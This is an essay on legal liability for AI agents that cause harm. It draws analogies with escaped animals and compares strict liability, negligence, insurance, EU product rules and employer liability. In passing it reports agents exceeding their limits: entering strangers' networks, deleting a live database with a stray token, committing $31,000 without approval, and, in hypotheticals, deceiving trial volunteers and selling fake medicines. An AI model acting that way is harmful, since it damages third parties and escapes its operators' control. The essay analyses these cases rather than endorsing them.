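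The EU's Article 55 doesn't specify how many days a company has to report an incident. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These rules apply to the developers of very large models, so they do not cover a small company that runs an agent on somebody else's model, though data protection law may. In the EU and the UK, a business that loses, alters or discloses personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the incident is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If an agent wiped a rental firm's customer records, the firm could have to report it, whatever model the agent used.

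The main difference is that Ohio's rule requires a keeper to report the escape itself. The sheriff needs to know about a loose tiger before it hurts anyone, while there is still time to act. Under the AI rules, a developer can often wait until the harm is done, and may have nothing to report if the harm is not severe enough.

Operators should have to report when an agent enters someone else's system without permission, or when they cannot stop it. They could count such incidents, and strangers have a strong interest in knowing about both kinds. A duty to report every overstepped limit would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, since many times a day an agent may open a file it should have ignored.

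### Telling and helping the victims

A report to the state does not necessarily warn the people in danger. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymized and aggregated. It is reasonable to keep details secret if they would help another attacker, but much harder to justify keeping an incident secret from a company whose network the agent has entered.

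The operator should tell that company what the agent reached, what it changed and whether any copies or stolen passwords remain. It should also keep its logs and help restore the data. No AI statute in California or New York gives every victim a right to this help, although a court can order a defendant to disclose documents once a claim has begun. By then, the victim may have spent months looking for a stolen password that the operator could have identified within hours.

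Under a version of the livestock rule, an operator would reimburse a victim for the cost of isolating the operator's agent. Under Ohio's rule, the operator would also reimburse public authorities, which would then have less reason to hesitate over the expense. A statute could cover a host's costs too.

### The right to detain, kill or block

In English law, section 7 of the Animals Act allows a landowner to detain stray livestock that nobody is controlling, without waiting for the keeper to act. He must tell the police and the owner, if known, within 48 hours, or he loses the right to detain the animals. He must give them up if the owner offers enough to pay for the damage they have done. After 14 days he may sell them at a market or public auction, unless a court case about them is under way. While he holds them, he must feed and water them properly.

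In England, the deadlines for horses are shorter. A person who detains a horse has 24 hours to give notice. If nobody claims it and pays for the damage within 96 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, that person becomes its owner.

Under section 9, a farmer who kills a dog to protect his livestock has a defence if the dog was attacking them, or was about to, and he had no other reasonable way to stop it. He also has a defence if the attack was over but the dog was still nearby, nobody had it under control and there was no practical way to find its owner. Reasonable belief in these facts is enough. In either case, he must tell the police within 48 hours.

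A company that finds a stranger's agent in its network should have at least as much freedom to stop it. The company can already block the agent, close the account it is using and end any program it has started on the company's machines. Websites may also refuse agents that carry no identifier for their owner, as Weinstock suggests in the Harvard Gazette. Stopping an agent usually destroys much less than shooting a dog, because the operator can start another copy. The company should therefore not have to prove that it had no alternative.

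For AI agents, the duties that come with detention are a more useful model than the power to sell. A company that isolates an agent should save a record of the agent's actions before deleting the agent, and should promptly notify the operator if it can identify one. These steps help an innocent operator discover that its agent has escaped. They also preserve the evidence the company will need for a claim.

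Sections 7 and 9 also suggest limits on a victim's right to block an agent. A landowner may detain cattle on his own land but may not collect them from the neighbour's farm. The right to block an agent should likewise stop at the edge of the victim's own network, just as the defence for guard dogs stops at the edge of the keeper's property. If the attack is coming from a hosting company's servers, the victim should ask the company to stop it.

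### Insurance for AI agents

Insurance helps a victim only if the policy covers what the agent did. An ordinary business liability policy mainly covers injury and property damage, so it may not pay when an agent deletes data or moves money. A cyber policy may cover some of these losses, but often only those of the business that bought it.

Some insurers are also withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer exclude all claims arising from generative AI from a general liability policy, including those for injury and property damage. A business with liability insurance could therefore find that it is not covered when its agent causes harm.

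Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI agents, because they have long records of dog bites but very little experience of what agents do. A fault in one popular model could also produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas one tiger's escape does not cause other keepers' animals to escape.

Dedicated AI cover does exist. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. This suits a customer service agent whose accuracy suddenly drops, but it is less suited to a dangerous agent, which can perform just as its tests predicted and still harm a stranger. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for agents. Such an audit is somewhat like the vet's inspection,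 except that the insurer has its own money at stake.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to insure an AI agent. If a legislature did require insurance, it should copy the British rule that a public authority must approve the policy's terms. Otherwise an operator could meet the requirement with a policy that excludes AI, and victims would still depend on the operator being able to pay from its own funds.

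### What evidence would show that a keeper did enough

Monroy advises companies that use autonomous systems to document their risk controls. Documents made before an escape are the most useful, because a policy written afterwards proves little about how the agent was running at the time.

| Duty | Position in late 2026 | Evidence that the keeper met it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before deployment | No official approval needed in California or New York | An independent test of the same model and tools, dated before deployment |
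| Limits on tools and credentials | Mostly advice, though carelessness can be negligence | A list of the agent's permissions, with a reason for each |
| Monitoring | Mostly advice, though carelessness can be negligence | Logs the agent could not alter, and the times at which a person read each alarm |
| A means of stopping the agent | Advice; both states have raised the possibility of requiring one | The result of a recent drill, including whether every copy stopped |
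| Incident notice | Law for developers of the largest models, and for many losses of personal data | The time of discovery and a copy of each notice |
| Help for victims | Mostly advice until a court orders disclosure | Preserved logs and a list of the systems the agent reached |
| Cooperation with people who block the agent | Mostly advice | A working emergency contact and a record of how quickly it answered |
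| Insurance | Not required by SB 53 or the RAISE Act | A policy in force on the day, with its AI exclusions |

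## Choosing between strict liability and negligence

An operator that tested its agent, limited its permissions and kept reliable logs will usually defeat a negligence claim, but it would still have to pay under strict liability. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most when a careful operator's agent does harm. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

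### The reasons for strict liability

Comments in the Restatement (Third) of Torts give six reasons for holding people liable, without proof of fault, for harm from dangerous animals they keep or explosives they use. Two concern incentives. Strict liability can make people take more care and do less of a dangerous activity. The other four concern fairness. The keeper of a tiger imposes a risk on neighbours who impose no similar risk in return, and gets a benefit that they do not share. The keeper's activity may be the only real cause of the harm, and the community may regard the rule as fair.

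Simons rejects the argument from exclusive causation, which holds that a person who is the only active cause of an injury should be strictly liable for it. Simons does not think a driver who has a heart attack and hits a pedestrian should be strictly liable, even though the driver is the only active cause. The argument fits break-ins by AI agents as poorly as it fits straying cattle.

Simons accepts the community's sense of fairness as a reason, but not as the main one. The Restatement cites evidence that American cattle owners think they should pay for damage done by their stray animals, even where the law does not require it. Operators of AI agents have had no time to develop such a custom. According to another comment, people tend to accept familiar risks and fear new ones. Public support for strict liability may therefore fade as agents become familiar, whether or not they become safer.

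The argument about care depends on what victims can prove. An explosion may destroy the evidence that a builder used too much dynamite, so a careless builder might win a negligence case. Simons considers this a weak reason for strict liability, because courts can deal with missing evidence in other ways. They can infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), or make the defendant prove that it took care.

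Many writers similarly argue that AI's decisions are too opaque for victims to prove fault, so the businesses that distribute AI should pay for all the harm it causes and rely on their insurance. Geistfeld, who summarises this argument in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, thinks the usual analysis is biased towards strict liability. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, also doubts that opacity is such an obstacle. Faulty software has killed people before, and it was possible to establish fault without finding the faulty line of code.

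A better argument for strict liability is that it encourages precautions a court would never think to demand. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm might buy a safer crane because it would have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, it might keep the old one, knowing that a victim would struggle to prove that it needed replacing. The operator of an AI agent faces much the same choice when deciding whether to switch to a more reliable model.

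The arguments about activity, one-sided risk and one-sided benefit fit AI agents best. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital had imposed no similar risk on the agent's operator. The risk is less one-sided between two companies whose agents work on each other's systems. One-sided benefit is harder to define, as Simons points out, because blasting, for example, makes buildings cheaper for everybody. An agent may likewise lower prices for its operator's customers, but the hospital gains little from that.

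### Why negligence does not limit activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses a mathematical model to show that negligence can make people careful without making them limit how much of a dangerous activity they do. Its main example is driving. A driver who takes proper care does not have to pay the pedestrians he hits, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive. He may go for a drive on a whim, even though every extra mile adds some risk. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for every injury, so he would drive only when the trip was worth more to him than the expected cost of accidents.

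In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies this reasoning to AI. He explains that a court hearing a claim against an SUV driver asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worthwhile. Weil expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a company should have trained and deployed a poorly understood model at all.

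Strict liability has a similar weakness on the victim's side. If drivers must compensate any pedestrian who crosses the road carefully, pedestrians have no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The choice therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to reduce. For AI agents, this is usually the operator's activity. A hospital, as a potential victim, can install security updates, but few people would want it to treat fewer patients to limit the number of records an agent could delete.

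The liability rule matters less when the victim is the injurer's customer and understands the risk. In Shavell's example, diners who know how often a restaurant's food makes people ill will take this into account when deciding whether to eat there. If they underestimate the danger, they will eat there too often under negligence. Strict liability prevents this because the price of a meal includes the cost of compensating them. Users of AI agents may also underestimate the danger, but they can at least choose whether to use one.

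### The difference in numbers

Suppose an agent's escape would cost strangers $2 million. Without safeguards, the agent has a 4 percent chance of escaping each year, so the expected harm is $80,000 a year. Safeguards costing $10,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 percent and the expected harm to $20,000. A reasonable operator would buy them, because they prevent $60,000 of expected harm a year.

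Suppose one agent earns its operator $60,000 a year and another earns $25,000. Under negligence, an operator that buys the safeguards owes nothing after an escape. After paying for them, it makes $50,000 a year from the first agent and $15,000 from the second, so it runs both. Under strict liability, it also pays an average of $20,000 a year in damages for each agent. The first still makes $30,000, but the second loses $5,000, so the operator switches it off.

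Switching off the second agent is the right decision, because it costs more than it is worth. Under negligence, its operator would gain $15,000 a year while strangers lost an average of $20,000 a year.

An agent is worth running if its value exceeds the cost of safeguards plus the remaining expected harm, a total of $30,000 a year in this example. Under negligence, a careful operator will run any agent worth more than the $10,000 it spends on safeguards. The two rules therefore lead to different decisions only for agents worth between $10,000 and $30,000 a year. If better safeguards at the same price cut the chance of escape to 0.01 percent, the expected harm would be $200 a year and the difference would almost disappear. This is a good reason to reserve strict liability for agents that remain dangerous even when operated carefully.

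The calculation assumes that the operator receives all the benefit from its agent. Suppose instead that the $25,000 agent fixes bugs in free software and is worth another $20,000 a year to the public. Its total value of $45,000 would then exceed its total cost of $30,000, so it would be worth running. Under strict liability, the operator would still switch it off, because it would bear the full cost and receive only $25,000 of the value.

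This is a stronger objection than the general complaint that strict liability discourages innovation. Weil answers that complaint by arguing that if faster AI development is worth the risk, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm. This answer works only when the people who benefit are paying customers. For free software, a government grant would be better than letting the operator leave its victims uncompensated.

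### Operators who cannot pay

The result changes if the operator has only $200,000 to lose. An escape would still cost strangers $2 million, but they could collect at most $200,000. Under strict liability, the operator expects to pay an average of $8,000 a year without safeguards and $2,000 with them. The safeguards save it $6,000 and cost $10,000, so it does not buy them. It also runs both agents, because even the second is worth $25,000 a year, far more than the $8,000 it expects to pay. Strangers bear most of the second agent's expected loss of $80,000 a year.

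Negligence can work better than strict liability for operators with little money, if courts can tell whether they took care. Under negligence, buying the safeguards removes the operator's liability, so it saves $8,000 rather than the $6,000 it would save under strict liability. This operator still wouldn't buy them. But an operator with $300,000 would buy the safeguards under negligence, where they save it $12,000, but not under strict liability, where they save it $9,000.

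For strict liability to reduce activity, the operator must be much richer. In this example, it would stop an operator from running the $25,000 agent only if the operator had at least $1.5 million to lose. A rich company could also avoid this pressure by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

### What compulsory insurance changes

Suppose the law requires every operator to buy $2 million of liability insurance. If the insurer checks the safeguards and sets its price accordingly, a policy will cost about $20,000 a year with them and $80,000 without, ignoring the insurer's own costs. Even the poorest operator now buys the safeguards, because they cut its premium by $60,000. It also stops running the $25,000 agent, because the policy and the safeguards together cost $30,000.

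The insurer's inspection is essential because if the insurer charges everyone the same price, operators gain nothing by buying safeguards and will skip them. The insurer will then have to charge $80,000, which makes even the $60,000 agent unprofitable. Compulsory insurance without inspection would therefore stop an agent that is worth running.

| Rule and operator | Does it buy safeguards? | $60,000 agent | $25,000 agent |
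|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, operator can pay in full | Yes | Runs, making $50,000 | Runs, making $15,000 |
| Strict liability, operator can pay in full | Yes | Runs, making $30,000 | Stops, since it would lose $5,000 |
| Strict liability, operator has $200,000 | No | Runs, making $52,000 | Runs, making $17,000 |
| Strict liability, $2 million policy with inspection | Yes | Runs, making $30,000 | Stops, since it would lose $5,000 |
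| Strict liability, $2 million policy without inspection | No | Stops, since it would lose $20,000 | Stops, since it would lose $55,000 |

The amount of insurance also matters. Suppose an AI operator with no other assets bought only $200,000 of coverage, the minimum Ohio requires of people who keep dangerous animals. The safeguards would then lower its premium by only about $6,000, and the operator would again have no reason to buy them. Legislators should base the minimum on the harm an agent could do, even though that harm is much harder to estimate for an AI agent than for a tiger.

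### Harm too large to insure

Some escapes could do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Weil points out that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting even larger. He therefore proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

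For example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The company would compensate them and pay punitive damages for the larger disaster the same deceptive behaviour could have caused. Weil accepts that this approach depends on how often such near misses occur. If there are 1,000 for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, he doubts punitive damages would do enough.

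Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. Punitive damages are no more useful than ordinary damages against an operator who has only $200,000, so they would be most useful against large developers.

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of nuclear plants and helps victims claim compensation. *I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) proposes treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and providing similar umbrella insurance. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. A company with capped liability has little reason to prevent damage above the cap, just like the operator with $200,000.

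*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but the case for regulation is stronger when operators are poor or anonymous. A legislature will probably need both for the most dangerous agents.

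### Making the developer pay for what remains

Operators may not be the best people to bear the remaining risk. Guerra, Parisi and Pi, in *Liability for Robots I*, point out that the threat of liability does not deter a robot, and that its operator may be unwise to overrule it when it makes better decisions than a person would. In their example, a self-driving car reaches an unusually slippery stretch of road. Its software is not defective just because it had no information about that road, but the manufacturer could design cars that learn about such places and share the information with other cars.

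They therefore consider combining negligence with strict liability. Their 2021 companion paper sets out an economic model of a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. This gives the manufacturer a reason to invest in safer designs. The manufacturer also passes its liability costs on in the robot's price, which gives operators a reason to use robots less.

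In the example of the two agents, a careful operator would owe nothing under this rule. The developer would expect to pay $20,000 a year for each agent and would have to raise its price by about that much. The $25,000 agent would again lose $5,000 a year, so the operator would switch it off. The developer would also be more likely than a small operator to have the money to pay a victim's claim.

The rule works less well if the developer charges every customer the same price. A travel agency would then help pay for the risks of a security firm that uses the same model to probe networks, and the security firm would have little reason to use it less. If the developer gives the model away, it has no price to raise.

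According to Guerra, Parisi and Pi, courts hold airlines rather than manufacturers liable for the harm that autopilots cause, partly because pilots have a duty to monitor the system and override it if necessary. That reasoning is weaker for an agent that can delete a database before anyone can react.

### What dog-bite laws could show

Researchers could test these theories using strict dog-bite statutes, which Simons notes exist in about half of American jurisdictions. They could compare the change in bites after a state adopted such a statute with the change over the same period in states that did not.

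Shavell's theory predicts that people will keep fewer dogs of the kinds that often bite, and that owners will take precautions a court could not easily have demanded. A good study would therefore measure both the number of dogs and the bites per dog. Hospital records would be better evidence than insurance claims, because strict liability makes it easier to claim for a bite, so claims could rise even while bites fell.

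Simons suggests that dog-bite statutes may reflect a sense that strict liability is fair to the person bitten. Their popularity with legislatures does not show that they prevent bites. Even a clear fall in bites would be only indirect evidence about strict liability for AI agents, because a family deciding whether to keep a dog may never think about liability, whereas a business with a thousand agents can compare the cost and profit of each one.

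### Henderson and Desai

Zachary Henderson's *Rethinking Robot Liability* (February 2026) makes three arguments against applying strict liability to every AI harm. First, AI activities differ too much for a single rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Second, negligence and product liability are flexible and have long dealt with new technologies. Legislation for particular fields can address possible catastrophes, and insurance can cover many of the remaining losses. Third, no current theory of tort could justify one system for harm done by AI and another for all other harm.

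Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also expect different uses of AI to need different rules, including strict liability for some. A different objection, published in Lawfare, is that strict liability and comparisons with wild animals divert attention from the people who build AI. A negligence trial has to examine what those people did, and this creates a public record. Under strict liability, some of that record would be lost, although a duty to report incidents could replace part of it.

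In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, November 2026), business law professor Deven Desai argues for strict liability on the grounds that AI programs probably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. He suggests using this argument against a company that loses control of software meant to stay in a sandbox.

Desai thinks AI companies' own warnings would strengthen such a case. When Anthropic applied in October to go public, its filing described extraordinary risks from its most advanced models. The filing is useful evidence that the company knew of the risks, but weaker evidence of their size, because companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

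Under section 20 of the Restatement, an abnormally dangerous activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. That supports the claim that the risk remains despite reasonable care, but a court might still say that deleted data is not physical harm.

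The activity must also be uncommon. Desai sees this as a difficulty, but thinks lawyers could make a strong case when the rogue AI is one that most people cannot use. Shavell would abolish the requirement. He argues that if strict liability is right for the only person in a town who does something dangerous, it should still be right when many people there do it. He found no other country with this requirement, and traces it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938. His argument supports keeping a dangerous model in the wild class even after many businesses start using it.

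Desai and Henderson disagree less than they seem to. Henderson objects to strict liability for all AI, while Desai's best example is an advanced system that escapes from its developer. Desai also concedes that strict liability might not restrain AI companies or compensate victims properly. The main question between them is whether negligence is enough when such a system escapes despite reasonable care. Shavell's model suggests it is not if the remaining risk is large and the company can pay.

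### Would a wild class answer Henderson's objections?

Limiting strict liability to a wild class largely answers the objection that AI systems differ too much for a single rule. The treadmill would fall outside the class, as would most agents that book hotels or draft emails. A travel agency that used a wild model would still face strict liability. It would expect to pay little in damages, but compulsory insurance could be expensive if insurers based premiums on the model, regardless of how each customer used it.

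A wild class only partly conflicts with Henderson's confidence in existing law. Negligence and product liability would still govern other AI systems, and victims of wild agents could use them too. But under negligence, however flexible, the victim bears any loss that occurs despite the operator's care. Henderson favours specific legislation for activities that could cause catastrophes, and a statute listing dangerous models and requiring their operators to carry insurance would qualify. A wild class that judges created without a statute would be harder to reconcile with Henderson's view.

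The objection to a separate tort system for AI is the hardest to answer. A "wild" class of AI systems can avoid it only if systems are put in the class because they are dangerous, not because they use AI. Logue's test in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* depends on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it, and could apply to any product or service that causes physical harm. Logue would not make an AI financial adviser pay whenever its clients lost money, because the adviser cannot control the market and a crash would hit many clients at once.

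Agents that can break into networks only partly meet Logue's test. Developers and operators can reduce the risk, but the risk is difficult to insure because many claims could arise at once. Strict liability would be easier to justify if the government covered losses above a certain amount, though it would then need to inspect safeguards as carefully as a private insurer would.

A legislature that used danger as its test for strict liability would also have to include some software that is not AI. Suppose a security firm writes a program that copies itself between computers and wipes them, then accidentally releases it. A hospital that loses its records to the program needs compensation just as much as one attacked by an AI agent, and did no more to create the risk. If only the hospital attacked by the AI agent could recover without proving negligence, Henderson's objection would be right.

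## Comparing the animal rules with product and employer liability

A court could treat an AI agent as a product and make the manufacturer pay, or as an employee and make the employer pay, instead of comparing it with an animal. Both alternatives have supporters who think the comparison with animals is a mistake.

### Built or merely trained

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that a robot's makers should be responsible for it as manufacturers. The philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, quotes the argument at length. Johnson and Verdicchio say that an animal's owner can only train a creature that already exists, whereas a manufacturer creates the robot. They add that engineers fully understand the robot's circuits, that human coders wrote its instructions, and that even a robot that learns depends on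 designers to set it up and people to train it. They accept that strict liability and negligence may both apply to robots, but only because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability.

In 2019, Danaher replied that the line between natural and artificial is a distraction. Farmers have bred domestic animals for particular traits over many generations, and robotics teams rely on techniques and parts that other people developed. He also argued that people don't fully understand their robots, because some of the software is opaque even to experts. Knowledge doesn't automatically bring responsibility, either. Scientists have mapped the neural circuits of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but nobody holds them responsible for what the worm does.

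Danaher's points about breeding and opacity fit today's AI models. Developers choose the data and reward some results over others, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the results improve. This is closer to breeding than to programming, because the developer selects for a behaviour without specifying how the model will produce it. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* noted in 2025 that researchers trying to understand how language models work internally had mainly studied models much smaller than commercial ones.

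The worm is a weaker argument because the scientists who mapped it did not make it or decide what it would be like, whereas the developer of a model does both. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also change it for every customer overnight, but a dog breeder who learns that one puppy bites cannot retrain the rest of the litter remotely. Johnson and Verdicchio were therefore right that makers should be responsible for what they make, although not because makers have complete knowledge of it.

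Danaher's point about control also supports stricter rules for AI. The neuroscientist José Delgado once implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop it charging at him. The law could require the owners of dangerous animals to carry such a device. Danaher thinks the main reason it doesn't is that people would consider this cruel, so the control we expect of owners depends partly on the animal's moral status. He leaves open whether robots could have moral status too. Unless an AI agent is shown to have it, its operator cannot use cruelty as a reason for having no off switch.

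### The EU's product rules in December 2026

The EU is about to apply product liability directly to AI agents. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and lists software as a product. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* set that start date by changing "after 9 December" in the original text to "after 8 December".

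Directives take effect through national laws, and some countries are late. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

Under the directive, the manufacturer normally pays. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if another company built the agent. The developer of a defective model inside the agent can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. This could include a company that retrains an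 open model and sells the result.

The victim must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

Opacity is less of an obstacle than in an ordinary negligence claim. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

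A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Unlike scienter, this defence depends on what science could have found, not on what the developer knew, so a developer gains nothing by refusing to test its model. The defence would still help developers with the faults that worry METR, which current tests may be unable to find.

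### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A victim can recover financial losses only if they result from one of these harms. ActuIA contrasts physical harm with the financial losses of an AI agent's customers. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves the customer to bear such losses.

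Under the directive, a family can claim if an agent wipes its photographs, but a hospital that loses its patient records cannot. Nor could the car-rental firms that lost their bookings when PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database. The directive is narrower in this respect than the English animal rules, which at least cover damage to business property.

A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. An agent that escapes during its developer's own tests may therefore fall outside the directive. By contrast, a tiger's keeper is liable from the day he acquires it, even if he never shows it to the public. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

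The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an agent for free is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that gives its software away to attract customers may be.

Product liability differs most from the rule for wild animals in requiring the victim to prove a defect. If an agent still has a 1 percent chance of escaping each year after its operator has bought every sensible safeguard, a victim could argue that it is defective because people are entitled to expect an agent never to break into a stranger's network. The manufacturer could reply that no available design is safer. If the court agrees, the victim gets nothing, whereas the keeper of a wild animal has to pay even if no stronger cage was possible.

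### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of the victims whom the product rules leave out. It dealt with claims that depend on fault and would not have made anyone strictly liable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, the directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their case and let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence.

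The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the decision official that October. A hospital that wants to sue an agent's operator must therefore rely on ordinary national rules on fault.

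The withdrawal remains controversial. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament. Socialist members wanted the proposal back, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But that act mainly sets duties for companies and lets regulators penalise them, which does not compensate victims.

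Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A framework limited to those companies would closely resemble the legal category of wild animals, but with membership based on what a model can do.

### The operator as employer

Lior rejects the division into wild and domestic and would instead use *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The people who control an AI agent, whom Lior calls its principals, would be liable without proof of fault. A judgment against the agent itself would be worthless because it has no money, and its principals can choose it carefully, supervise it, buy insurance and decide how much to use it.

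An AI agent may have several principals. Lior gives the example of a security robot that ran over a small child at a California shopping centre. If the shopping centre owned the robot and chose its route, it would probably be the principal. A designer who knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software would also be a principal, and the victim could recover the full amount from either. Similarly, allowing an animal to have several keepers lets the victim recover in full from any of them.

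Ordinary employer liability requires a wrong by the employee. If a courier is driving carefully and hits a child who runs out in front of the van, the courier was not negligent, so neither he nor his employer owes anything. An AI agent has no legal duties and so can never be negligent. If the rule were applied literally, the agent's operator would never have to pay.

Lior argues that the principal of an AI agent is liable in its own right, not for somebody else's wrong. The difference may matter to the principal, even if it doesn't matter to the victim, because an insurance policy may cover only one of the two kinds of liability.

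Dropping the requirement solves the problem, but the owner of a self-driving van might then have to pay for the child's injuries even if no driver could have stopped in time. A better solution is to ask whether a person who did what the agent did would have committed a wrong. PocketOS's agent would fail this test, because an engineer who used a stray access token to delete a live database would have been careless. Kolt cites a similar suggestion by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who would judge AI agents by objective standards because the agents lack intentions.

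### Leaving the job

The employee's wrong must also fall within the scope of the job. If the courier borrows the van to visit a friend and hits a cyclist on the way, his employer may not have to pay. American lawyers call such a trip a "frolic". A short stop for a sandwich is a "detour", and the employer usually remains liable.

Lior maintains that an AI agent cannot go on a frolic, because it exists only to serve its principal's purposes. This claim is less plausible now than it was in 2020. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, which served no obvious purpose of OpenAI's. In most departures, though, the agent is still trying to serve its principal. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted the database while trying to fix a problem for PocketOS. Agents often do harm by pursuing a task too zealously, and an employer can be liable for an over-zealous employee.

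Kolt borrows from the wider law on agents and principals without claiming that AI agents are agents in the legal sense. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which customers the agent may target or what it may sell. A human agent would have to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification.

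Suppose this agent starts selling fake medicines. Under the American rules that Kolt describes, the user would be liable if he authorised the sales or approved them afterwards. He would also be liable if he was negligent in choosing, training or supervising the agent, provided the harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that the foreseeability limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is hard to predict.

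Kolt also warns against applying agency law too simply. A principal is usually less responsible for an agent he controls less, so operators could reduce their liability by not supervising their agents. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The best reason for treating the operator as the keeper is similar.

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI*, from June 2026, gives more weight to the user's lack of control. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes plans as commitments that limit what a person will consider doing later. When people act together, each fits their plan to the others'. Yao uses this theory to identify when an agent left the plan its user had endorsed, with the agent's log as the main evidence, but does not believe that AI agents really share plans with their users.

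Yao distinguishes an agent that chooses an unauthorised means from one that changes its goal. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. The sponsorship was still a means to the goal Heyneman had set. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would fall mainly on whoever let the agent make such commitments without setting a spending limit or requiring it to ask for confirmation.

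A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm without being asked has changed its goal. Yao treats this as a frolic, so the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for designing a product that could drift so far without checking with the user.

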